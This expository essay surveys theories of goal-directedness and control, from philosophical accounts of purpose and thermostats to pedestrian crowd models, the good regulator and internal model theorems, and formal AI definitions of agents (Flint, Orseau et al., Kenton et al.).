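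Tugby compares these cases with a puzzle about electrical wires. We might define a live wire as one that would pass a current if a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor makes contact. The wire is live until then, but the definition implies that it isn't. Similarly, some radiator valves turn off the heating when they detect an open window. A tester who opened a window would see the valve let the room get colder, and might conclude that it had never controlled the temperature.

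The philosopher David Lewis tried to repair such definitions by requiring the relevant internal properties to stay the same for long enough. This helps with the wire, and perhaps with the cat, but not with outside interference. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered adding "if there were no obstacles" on Braithwaite's behalf. But as Tugby points out, nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome will happen unless something prevents it.

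Tugby therefore suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power that explains how a system would respond to disturbances but is not defined by those responses. This fits how testers already work, since they take a steady variable as evidence of a mechanism and then look for the mechanism. But it gives them no new way to find out which goal a system has. Tugby also concedes that impossible goals are a difficulty, and it is indeed odd to credit an alchemist with the power to make the philosopher's stone.

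### Control as a rate of success

Another way to deal with exceptions is to treat control as a matter of degree. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie got the result he intended, but he would almost certainly have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or slightly faster. On Shepherd's account, an agent's control over carrying out an intention is the agent's rate of success across a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances in which the agent has that intention and tries to carry it out. If Bill aims for the bullseye in 100 such circumstances and hits it in 11, his control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11. If he gets within an inch of it in 46, his control by that looser standard is 0.46.

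The cat's turning to the salmon no longer counts against its control over catching mice, because it has stopped trying to catch them. But the success rate depends on which circumstances are included in the set. Suppose a thermostat's heater can keep a room at most 25 degrees warmer than outside, so it can hold the room at 20 degrees on any night down to −5. In a town where one winter night in ten is colder than that, it succeeds on 90% of winter nights, and in a town where half are colder, it succeeds on 50%. Shepherd counts a set of circumstances as well selected if it gives an interesting measure, so there is no single figure for how much control the thermostat has.

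Shepherd's measure also requires knowing the intention beforehand. Someone who didn't know what Bill was aiming at would have to work it out before calculating his success rate, and introducing disturbances could help.

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) does not treat control as enough to make something an agent. Shepherd accepts that engineers and biologists can describe a system as having control when they model it in terms of goal-states. But when an agent exercises control, its behaviour serves its mental states. Such a state must represent something as to be done and must help, non-accidentally, to move the agent towards it. The state must also belong to the agent as a whole. For example, a person does not control the early stages of visual processing in their brain, even though that processing may be controlled.

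Some actions would fail the disturbance test. Kelley argues in *A Control Theory of Action* that an action can succeed by the agent's own standards without feedback. A frog, for example, cannot correct its tongue's path once it strikes at a fly. If someone moved the fly mid-strike, the frog would miss, as a mere mechanism would, but moving the fly between strikes would show that the frog aims. Kelley's contrasting example is a sunflower growing towards the sun, which we can call goal-directed although it has no psychological states and therefore no standards of its own.

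### Does purpose lie in history or in the mind?

In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. A cat crouches at mouseholes because crouching there has tended to produce mice, for this cat or its ancestors. This explains why the cat is waiting for a mouse, not cream, even if no mouse comes.

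If parts in a scrapyard fell together by accident and formed a working thermostat, it would pass every test that a shop-bought one passes. Anyone who thinks a goal requires the right history would have to say that this thermostat has none, while anyone who requires only plasticity and persistence would count it as goal-directed. Which answer is better probably depends on the question. An engineer who wants to predict what the device will do when the weather changes can ignore its past, but a biologist who asks why geese roll eggs back to their nests has to consider the history of that behaviour.

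Woodfield held that in the central cases of having a goal, someone wants something and believes that an action will help bring it about. Simpler organisms and machines, in his view, have goals only so far as something inside them resembles wanting and believing. This easily explains how someone can seek the Holy Grail, since people can want what doesn't exist. But whether a thermostat has a goal then depends on how much resemblance is enough, which the disturbance test can't settle.

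### Could the iron filings have a goal after all?

James used the filings as his example of something without a goal, but this is less obvious on a theory developed by the biologist Daniel McShea. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that food-seeking organisms, thermostats and torpedoes are organised in the same way. In each case, something moves within a larger structure, which McShea calls a *field*, that directs it in a general way without precisely determining what it does. For a bacterium, the field is the spread of a chemical through the water. Lee and McShea suggest that for someone groping for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall.

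The field is so much larger than the thing inside it that it can direct the thing from almost any starting point, and direct it back after a push, without anything having an intention. According to *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), polarised light can direct a beetle in this way. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, use the theory to argue against a sharp division between systems that intend or prefer and those that don't.

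The filings seem to qualify. They move within a magnetic field, fly to the magnet from any side, and resume their course after a slight nudge. McShea requires that the field not precisely determine the behaviour, which might exclude the filings, since James thought their path was fixed. But friction and draughts also affect that path, so a filing differs from a bacterium only by degree on this point.

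A magnetic field pulls the filings, but a bacterium in a chemical gradient swims using its own energy and changes how often it tumbles according to what it senses. If a poison stopped it swimming, it would drift at random, because the gradient doesn't pull it. The theory describes something the bacterium and the filings have in common, but it leaves out the link between sensing and action that the disturbance test is meant to detect. It also has trouble explaining a search for the Grail, because no field spreads out from an object that doesn't exist. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) also challenges the theory, describing it as treating all systems on the model of artefacts.

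### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the question of what counts as a goal and propose measuring how goal-directed a system is. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the proportion of moves that would do so by chance. On a line, R is 0.5. Random movement therefore scores 0 on average, and a system that always moves towards its goal scores 1. Plasticity is

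Q = 1/S

where S is how much longer the path gets, on average, for each extra unit of starting distance. A system that always goes straight to its goal has an S of 1 and so a Q of 1.

Lee and McShea applied these measures to *E. coli* swimming along a channel towards an attractive chemical. Persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, which means that only about 52 of every 100 half-second moves went the right way. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. Then a person had to find a heat source under a metal plate by touching points on a grid with one finger. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, and plasticity was only 0.18. On average the person couldn't feel heat until about four grid units from the source, so much of each path was searching. They don't compare the two species, because the tasks were so different. They conclude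 that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

These measures cannot replace James's obstacle. Filings that fly straight to a magnet would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well above the person. The robot that stopped at the wall also has a persistence of 1, because all four of its moves brought it closer to the goal. A robot that went round the wall would make 18 moves, 4 of them away from the goal, and with R at 0.5 its persistence would be 0.56, so detours of the kind James admired lower the score. Lee and McShea would not be troubled by this, since they intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and anyone using them has to know where the goal is.

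### Dennett's thermostat

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett said that we take the *intentional stance* when we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts what the thing does, then for Dennett it has those beliefs and goals in the only sense there is, and looking for a further fact that makes them real is a mistake. On this view, a thermostat believes that the room is too cold, wants it warmer, and turns on the heating.

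Treating a thermostat as having a goal makes its behavior easier to predict. Someone who knows only that it "wants" 20 degrees can predict what will happen when a window opens, whether the heat comes from a gas boiler or an electric heater. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is does not help us predict anything we didn't already know, so on this view not everything has a goal.

The cart on a spring and its motorised twin are a harder case because they move identically under every ordinary push. "It wants to be at the mark" predicts both equally well. Dennett could answer that the intentional stance gains nothing for the spring cart, since the law of the spring is just as simple, but that law also predicts the motorised cart. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* contrasts this approach, which defines goal-directedness by predictions of behaviour, with one based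 on how a system represents and uses its goal. On the second approach, only the motorised cart could qualify as goal-directed, and a tester can tell it from the spring cart by freezing its sensor.

Dennett agreed that an ordinary thermostat has very little in the way of a mind. It does nothing to stop someone unplugging it, and its inner workings could just as well regulate the water in a tank. He imagined adding to it bit by bit, so that it could see the occupants shiver, buy its own fuel and check the windows for draughts. Its internal states would then suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and it would become more natural to say that they were about the warmth of a house. He didn't think there was any step in this process at which real beliefs and desires would suddenly appear.

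### Wanting, and being aware of wanting

A system can have a reference value without having a desire or being conscious, although James took the pursuit of ends as the mark of a mind. A sleeping person's body stays near 37 degrees, by shivering or sweating if necessary. The person needn't have any desire about this, and few people know their temperature. Similarly, when a doctor shines a light into an unconscious patient's eyes, the pupils often still narrow, which reduces the light reaching the retina. The patient doesn't experience the light or wish to dim it.

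A desire also does things that a thermostat's setting does not. It can go unacted on for years, as when someone wants to see Venice but never books a ticket. It competes with other desires and combines with the person's beliefs. If Romeo hears that Juliet has gone to her cousin's house, the same desire to see her takes him there instead. Perceptual control theorists can reply that a desire is a reference value high in the hierarchy, which acts by changing the settings below it. That may be right, but there is little evidence for those upper levels.

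Disturbances can provide evidence of desire in this richer sense if they change a creature's beliefs as well as the obstacles in its way. A tester could let Romeo overhear a false report and see whether he changes course. Disturbances are much less useful for detecting consciousness. Huxley's point about the pithed frog still holds, because the mathematics of control does not imply that a controller feels anything. The test can also miss consciousness that is present. Surgical patients sometimes wake during an operation while a drug still paralyses their muscles. They may be in pain and desperate to move but cannot resist the knife, so an observer who relied on James's criterion would class them with sticks and stones, as things without minds.

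## What changes when something is modelled as a controller and not as a particle?

A particle model predicts a thing's path from the forces on it, whereas a controller model uses a reference value to predict where the controlled variable will stay. If the modeller also knows the disturbance, they can use the controller model to predict the action, since the action has to cancel most of the disturbance. The two models may make the same predictions as long as nothing disturbs the thing.

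### A walker in a crosswind

Suppose a man follows a straight painted line across an empty square on a still day. A recording of his walk fits both a particle model and a controller model, but the reason for his straight path differs between them. In the particle model, he goes straight because no sideways force acts on him, while in the controller model, it is because he is keeping his distance from the line near zero.

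Then a crosswind pushes him with a steady force of 20 newtons for four seconds and stops. With nothing to oppose it, this force would accelerate him sideways at 0.25 metres per second squared. For the controller model, suppose his feet push him back with 400 newtons for every metre he is from the line, and that he settles within four seconds. The predictions are now very different:

| | Particle model | Controller model |
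|---|---|---|
| Still air | On the line | On the line |
| After 4 seconds of wind | 2 m off the line, drifting at 1 m/s | 5 cm off the line |
| 4 seconds after the wind stops | 6 m off the line | On the line |
| Sideways push from his feet in the wind | None | 20 newtons against the wind |

Newton's laws apply to the man as much as to a stone, so the particle model would give the right path if it were given every force on him, including the push from his feet. But only the controller model can calculate that push. The particle model would also need very accurate forces. Overlooking a force of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, would put its predicted path more than 22 metres wrong after a minute. In the controller model, the same force moves him 2.5 millimetres.

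To make a prediction with the controller model, somebody has to find out the man's reference value. The prediction fails as soon as that value changes, for example when he decides to go and look at a fountain. It also fails when he can't push back against the wind, as on smooth ice, where the wind will carry him off much as the particle model predicts.

A modeller could make the particle model match the controller model's predictions in any wind by adding an imaginary spring that pulls the man towards the line. But the painted line exerts no force on him. If workmen repainted it half a metre to the left, he would follow it there, and if fog hid it, the pull would disappear. The modeller has described a controller in the notation of a particle, which is roughly what the best-known model of crowds does.

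### Pedestrians who move as if pushed

In the 1970s, L. F. Henderson found that measurements of pedestrian traffic matched the equations for fluid flow fairly well. But *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* objects that his model assumed pedestrians conserve energy and momentum when they meet, as colliding molecules do. Two people who stop to let each other pass lose their momentum and then set off again using their own energy.

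The physicists Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, kept the idea of forces but changed what they stand for. Leaving out a limit on speed, their main equation for a pedestrian's velocity v is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + f_people + f_walls + f_attractions + random variation

Here v₀ is the pedestrian's desired speed, e is his desired direction, and τ sets how quickly he returns to them. The other terms are repulsion from people and walls, attraction to things such as friends and shop windows, and random variation in behaviour. In the simulations, v₀ averages 1.34 metres per second and τ is half a second, so someone walking 1 metre per second too slowly speeds up at 2 metres per second squared. The repulsion from a wall is about 0.34 metres per second squared one metre away and 4.1 half a metre away.

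Helbing and Molnár say that a social force represents a pedestrian's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. He produces the physical force himself; his surroundings don't exert it on his body. In the simulations, anything outside a pedestrian's 200-degree field of view has half its usual effect on him. A pedestrian also repels others more strongly from the space in front of him, where he needs room for his next step. Two people can therefore react to each other with different strengths, whereas two colliding billiard balls always push each other equally hard.

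The first term of the equation is a control loop, with the desired velocity as its reference value and 1/τ as its gain. It controls the pedestrian's velocity, whereas the man on the painted line controls his distance from the line. If a pedestrian in this model has a mass of 80 kilograms and walks towards a destination 50 metres ahead in a steady 20-newton crosswind, his path will curve up to about 1.7 metres downwind before he arrives, because he keeps turning towards his destination instead of returning to his original line.

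Two streams of simulated pedestrians walking in opposite directions form lanes when they follow only these rules. The number of lanes grows with the width of the walkway, and a walkway ten metres wide has about four. At a narrow door, people from one side pass through for a while, then the crowd on the other side stops them and takes over. The simulated pedestrians don't plan either pattern, and observers have seen both in real crowds.

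The model doesn't explain how a pedestrian finds his way, however. The modeller supplies the corners of the shortest route, and the pedestrian heads for the next one. Romeo would get round his wall in this model because the modeller had already worked out the detour.

### Rings that nobody plans

Powers instead modelled crowds by starting with what each person perceives. *CROWD* (Powers, 1989) describes a program that simulates up to 255 people, each with up to six control systems: two for avoiding collisions, two for reaching a destination, and two for staying near another person. A simulated person senses how close everyone else is, roughly by the size of their images, and adds this up separately for the left and the right. The difference between the two sums steers him, and their total slows him down.

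The user sets reference values and gains, not paths. The avoidance systems act only when the sensed proximity rises above its reference value. If that value equals the highest proximity one person can produce, the simulated person, whom Powers compares to a cowardly bully, walks straight into individuals but goes round groups.

In 1992, Powers and the sociologists Clark McPhail and Charles Tucker used simulations of this kind to study temporary gatherings. If several people each try to get about equally close to a speaker without getting too close to one another, they spread out into a ring or an arc around the speaker, although nobody has a reference value for being in one.

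These simulations produced the right general shape more easily than a realistic one. In *Simulating arcs and rings in gatherings* (Tucker, Schweingruber and McPhail, 1999), simulating only separate individuals produced a highly symmetrical ring that looked little like real gatherings. Simulating pairs of people produced an arc, which still didn't look right. The gatherings looked more like those in parks and at rallies once other simulated people disturbed them. This compares only shapes, so it is rather weak evidence for the particular control systems inside each person.

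In *Logical and sub-logical analysis*, Powers (1993) says he first gave each simulated person a map of the surrounding crowd, with gaps to aim for. With 10 or 15 people making maps, the program became very slow, so he removed the maps and kept only proximity avoidance. The simulated people still found their way out of dead ends and around crowds. Observers would say that a simulated person was looking for the opening, but that person sensed only proximity to the left and right and the direction and proximity of the destination.

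CROWD is not a general solution to James's wall. When a simulated person is heading straight for someone, the program has to vary his direction at random to prevent an impasse. A person who slows to a complete stop is stuck, because he can't turn without moving.

CROWD and the social force model are similar enough that a programmer could rewrite much of one in the terms of the other. In both, each simulated person tries to get somewhere and reacts to whatever is nearby. Lanes and rings form in different situations, so producing one is not evidence against the model that produced the other.

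### Disturbing one person in a crowd

Experiments on single walkers are more informative than observing a crowd's overall pattern. In virtual reality, an experimenter can surround a participant with simulated people and make some turn or change speed. Simulated people can't push anyone, so any response depends on what the participant sees. William Warren calls this link between neighbours' movements and a person's own walking *visual coupling*, according to Brown University's *Seen and 'herd'* (2022).

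*The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human ‘flocking’* uses an experiment of this kind to compare two models. In the "omniscient" model, each walker has the true positions and velocities of the neighbours. In the visual model, each walker has only what he sees of them, and he turns and changes speed to cancel their motion across his field of view and the growth or shrinkage of their images. The reference value for both is zero.

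The virtual crowd had five people in a row 1.5 metres away and seven in a row at 3.5 metres. On each trial, some turned by 10 degrees or changed speed by 0.3 metres per second. Participants responded more when these changes were mainly in the near row. The omniscient model needs a separate rule to make a neighbour's influence fade with distance, but in the visual model the fading follows largely from geometry. When someone ahead speeds up, their image shrinks at a rate inversely proportional to the square of their distance, so it shrinks about 5.4 times as fast at 1.5 metres as at 3.5 metres. The visual model also fitted the data better.

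*Is the neighborhood of interaction in human crowds metric, topological, or visual?* varied the density of a virtual crowd to find out which people in it influence a walker. The results ruled out the idea that a walker responds to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and best fitted the idea that everyone the walker can see has some influence. In the original social force model, by contrast, a person hidden behind someone else repels the walker as strongly as if in plain view.

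These experiments are good evidence that walkers respond to what they see, but they do not compare CROWD with the social force model. The experimenters also asked participants to walk with the virtual crowd, and that instruction more or less supplied the reference value. They recorded which way participants walked, but the test for the controlled variable would also require measuring whether participants kept the motion in their view near zero.

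More recently, *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds* (2025) varied where people were trying to go. Volunteers crossed an area 8 metres by 6 metres, and each was told which gate to enter and leave by. Groups walking straight towards each other form lanes, but the lanes became less distinct as the volunteers' directions became more varied. They disappeared at a spread of about 16 degrees, which broadly agrees with the paper's theory. On a crossing of this length, 16 degrees takes a person about two gates to one side. The people and the floor stayed the same, so a model that left out where each person wanted to go could not have predicted the change.

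Pedestrians avoid robots in much the same way as they avoid other people. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (2026) compared pedestrians who met a robot in a crowd with those who met another person. Their turning rates typically differed by less than two degrees per second, and their accelerations were also nearly the same. This fits a person who controls how close he is to whatever is in front of him, but it fits a particle pushed away by a repulsive force equally well.

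Pedestrians may be reluctant to walk between two people who are talking, and both models could fail to predict this. *Invisible walls* (2026) studies how pedestrians get round people who are interacting, using actors in front of an art mural and a computer-vision system that measures distances. A model in which only bodies repel, or one in which walkers sense only proximity, would treat the gap between two people in conversation the same as an equally wide, equally empty gap between two strangers. To predict that pedestrians avoid only the first gap, a modeller has to add something that represents the conversation.

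### Must a good regulator be a model?

A controller model has to put a sensor, a reference value and a link to the action inside the walker. Researchers have long disputed whether the walker must also contain a model of his surroundings. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, thought they had proved that he must, and concluded that the brain has to learn by forming models of its environment.

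In their theorem, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its *entropy*, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. In symbols, there is a mapping

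h: S → R

from the system's states S to the regulator's actions R.

A heating system illustrates the proof. If the regulator sometimes heats the room to 20 degrees in cold weather and sometimes to 18, it isn't optimal, because the temperature would vary less if it produced whichever temperature was already more common slightly more often. An optimal regulator must therefore produce the same temperature whenever the weather is cold. It might be able to do this with either a gas heater or an electric one, but the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. This leaves a list with one action for each kind of weather, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

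This is a weaker claim than the one in Conant and Ashby's title. A regulator that chooses at random between the gas and electric heaters could be just as successful without being a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex. If one action suits every kind of weather, a regulator that ignores the weather counts as a model of it. Because entropy measures only how constant the outcome is, a room that is always at 5 degrees scores as well as one that is always at 20.

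Kennaway objects that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats. The regulator in the proof responds to the state of the system, such as the weather, whereas a thermostat senses only the temperature it controls. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem covered such devices too, because the room temperature carries information about the weather. But they considered them inferior, because they respond only after an error occurs. They contrast this with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose blood temperature rises without falling first because its skin senses the cold and its nervous system reacts in advance.

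The output of the thermostat with a gain of 50 settles at a particular level for each outdoor temperature, which gives a mapping from weather to heating. But moving the thermostat to a leakier house, where the same heat output warmed the room half as much, would roughly double that level. The mapping therefore depends on the house as well as the thermostat.

For Kennaway, a device contains a model if signals inside it relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding things outside. A thermostat has a reading, a setting and a gain, and none of them represents the walls, the heater or the weather. Its designer had to know that heating warms a room, but the thermostat works without that knowledge. Kennaway accepts that the reading is a very simple model of the room's temperature, but points out that a thermometer has the same model and controls nothing.

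For certain linear systems with random disturbances, the best possible controller is a simple linear rule. A device that just applies this rule behaves identically to one that calculates the best actions from an explicit statistical model. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a controller contains a model, and the identical behaviour doesn't show that the simple device contains one.

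### When the error must be exactly zero

The *internal model principle* is a more specific claim from control engineering. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) explains that high gain reduces an error, but a controller can eliminate the error only if it contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow or cancel.

A controller driven only by error receives no outside information while the error is zero. If the disturbance keeps changing, the action must keep changing to match it, so the controller has to generate those changes itself.

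The integrating controller shows how small such a model can be. When there is no error, it holds its action constant, which is right for a constant disturbance. Its "model" of the weather is that the weather stays the same. If the outdoor temperature falls by 3 degrees an hour, the heating has to keep rising, so some error has to remain. With k at 0.1 per minute and no delay, the room stays half a degree too cold while the fall continues. A second integrator would remove this error, because it lets the controller keep increasing the heating at a steady rate even with no error. To cancel a regular daily swing completely, the controller would need an internal part that oscillates once a day.

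Wonham's first result assumes that the whole system always reaches perfect regulation, that the controller is driven from outside only when there is an error, and that the controller's state distinguishes between the different states of the source of the signals. It follows that the controller contains a faithful copy of how the source changes. His second result doesn't assume error feedback. It shows that if perfect regulation continues despite a sufficiently wide range of changes to the source and the equipment, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

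These results don't contradict Kennaway's claim about the ordinary thermostat, which never removes its error completely. They also require only a model of how the disturbance changes, not a model of the house. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find it difficult to justify one of the assumptions behind a standard version of the principle. They prove that an observer can interpret a controller with such an internal model as updating beliefs about its surroundings. But this updating is very limited, because the beliefs change over time without making any real use of what the controller senses.

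### Beliefs that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to systems that regulate imperfectly and sense only part of their surroundings. In the paper, a system is a good regulator if, from some starting state, it and its surroundings stay forever within a range that an observer counts as good. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently.

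Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Once the system is running, the temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. At the start of each minute, the room is at 19 or 20 if the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 if it is off.

An observer can treat the "on" state as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. Someone who believed this and heated the room for a minute would expect 20 or 21, and a reading of 21 would then rule out 20. The thermostat is now off, but its "off" state stands for the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is less precise but still correct, and Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget details.

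The proof is short because the "beliefs" are a list of which outside states can occur with each inside state. The beliefs update consistently if and only if the two systems never reach a pair of states that isn't on that list. The theorem covers systems that move in discrete steps without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random ones.

The theorem is so general that the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues point out that a doorstop, which has only one state, can count as a good regulator that permanently believes the door is in one of its acceptable positions. A marble resting in a bowl would qualify too, so the theorem doesn't separate controllers from things in passive equilibrium. At the other extreme, they describe a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. They emphasise that the observer chooses both the goal and the interpretation,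 although the system's behaviour limits which interpretations will work.

Kennaway and Virgo and colleagues therefore disagree less about thermostats than about what counts as a model. Kennaway wants to know what is inside the device, while Virgo and colleagues' theorem concerns how someone can describe it from outside. An experimenter could test whether the man on the painted line has a model of the wind in Kennaway's sense by using a fan to blow a gust at him every five seconds until he was used to it, and then skipping one. If he only corrected errors, he would stay on the line. If something inside him had come to reproduce the rhythm of the gusts, he would lean toward the fan when the missing gust was due and step off the line on that side.

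## How do formal definitions of an agent use interventions?

Researchers in artificial intelligence want to recognise which systems pursue goals, partly because a machine may pursue its goals in ways its designers didn't expect. Several have tried to define an agent precisely enough to test for one. Their definitions differ in what, if anything, an experimenter has to change, and in which of James's filings, a thermostat and Romeo count as agents.

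### Returning to a target after a push

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something perturbs it on the way. A perturbation can be a disturbance, such as a push, or an obstacle, such as a barrier.

One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

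x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The program raises a guess that is too low and lowers one that is too high, until x settles at 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program continues from the new value and usually reaches the same answer. The basin of values that lead to 1.414 doesn't include every number the computer can store, although Flint says it does. Changing the guess to −1 leads to −1.414, and changing it to 100 makes each guess further off than the last.

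A ball in a valley also fits the definition, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and does so again after a push. Flint accepts this but calls the ball and valley a weak case, because they recover from only a few kinds of perturbation. A barrier across the slope, for example, would stop the ball. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. James used much the same comparison to separate purpose from mechanism, but Flint uses it to separate two points on a continuous scale. Some things aren't on the scale at all. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit, and a water molecule outside a capped bottle has no tendency to go back in.

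Under this definition, the filings and their magnet are an optimising system, even though a card between them can stop the filings from reaching the magnet. The definition also covers a thermostat and its room, which return to about 20 degrees after a cold night, and Romeo, Juliet and whatever lies between them. It doesn't require sensing or a power supply, so it includes things in passive equilibrium as well as controllers.

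Flint distinguishes goal-directed systems from mechanical ones by their *retargetability*, meaning that a tiny change can give the system a new target and leave everything else working as before. Turning a thermostat's dial does this. Romeo also seems easy to retarget, since he was in love with Rosaline until he saw Juliet at a party. Iron filings drawn to a magnet get a new target only if someone moves the magnet.

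A reviewer of Flint's essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can achieve its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and that without this requirement, a spreading infection and runaway global warming would fall into the same category as an intelligent machine. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly argues that a system can compensate for perturbations without being an agent in the strong sense, because it may have no organisation of its own for anticipation.

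### Which description predicts better?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A *device* description states which output follows each input. An *agent* description states a goal and works out from it what the system should do. They start with even odds, so after watching some behaviour, the probability that the system is an agent is

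P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

Here A is the probability of that behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals considered, and D is the corresponding average for the device descriptions.

Suppose there is only one device description and one agent description of something moving on a grid, with food several squares to its right. The device description is that it moves right with probability 0.9 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/30. The agent description is that it takes the next step of the shortest route to the food with probability 0.9 and each of the other three steps with probability 1/30. It moves right four times. Under both descriptions, this has probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so the probability that it is an agent is still one half. More steps toward the food along the same open row would not change this, because both descriptions give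 each step the same probability.

After someone builds a wall, the shortest route to the food begins with two steps up and two to the right. If the system takes those four steps, as Romeo would, A is again 0.656 but D is only 0.0009, and the probability of an agent rises to 0.999. If it tries twice to move right and stays where it is, as the filings would, D is 0.81 and A is 0.0011, and the probability falls to 0.001. In this example the two descriptions gave different predictions only after an intervention, though the formula doesn't require one.

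Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacted only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. When they made an object go straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The method still classified an object as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it could have done so in 36. It classified an object that only turned whenever it met a wall as a device, so avoiding obstacles was not enough to count as an agent.

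These results depend on which descriptions the observer considers. A device description that included the direction of the magenta balloon might have predicted the straight path about as well as the agent descriptions did. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

They class a falling stone as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and they would presumably class the filings as devices too. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting". The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the current position without looking ahead. But a list of its numerical weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is very short, so they think there is a strong case for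 describing it as an agent.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition is meant to exclude things that produce a good result by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A method based only on behaviour, such as Orseau's, might class the rock as an agent because it stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't meet the definition.

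They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U):

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. The mouse can't see the cheese before it chooses, but over many trials it can learn what p and q are. Its chances of getting the cheese are then:

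| p (goes the way it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | If it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the graph, with one *mechanism* for each variable. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness p, the one for U is the cheese's usual place q, and the one for D is the mouse's rule. An experimenter finds the arrows between mechanisms by changing one while holding the others fixed, and giving the mouse enough trials to learn of the change:

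1. Change q from 0.9 to 0.1. The mouse switches from right to left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule.
2. Put q back and change p from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse switches to left again, because slipping now usually takes it to the right. There is also an arrow from the ice to the rule.
3. Hand out the cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up, and change p again. The rule no longer responds, so the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
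4. End the lottery, put the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses, and change q again. The rule doesn't respond to this either, so the mouse had been adapting because its choice made a difference.

The arrow from the cheese to the rule therefore marks D as a decision and U as what the decision is for. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct graph under certain assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice available and that the experimenter can change every mechanism. The procedure can mistake two agents with the same goal for one, as it would with Romeo and Juliet if both wanted only to be together.

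Even if the magnet backed away whenever the filings approached, they would keep moving towards it. But if Romeo learned that Juliet's family would send her away as soon as they saw him coming, he would stay out of sight, so by this test he is an agent and the filings are not.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when it was cold, making the room colder, so they don't count the thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They say much the same of programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to what actions do, but the finished program usually can't, because training has stopped. For this reason, AlphaGo's finished network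 would presumably not count as an agent, although it looked very much like one to Orseau and colleagues.

### Why a thermostat passes one test and fails the other

Opening a window changes a room's temperature but not how the heater affects it. A thermostat can compensate for this, so it passes the test for the controlled variable. Replacing the heater with a cooler changes the effect of the thermostat's action, which its rule cannot adjust for.

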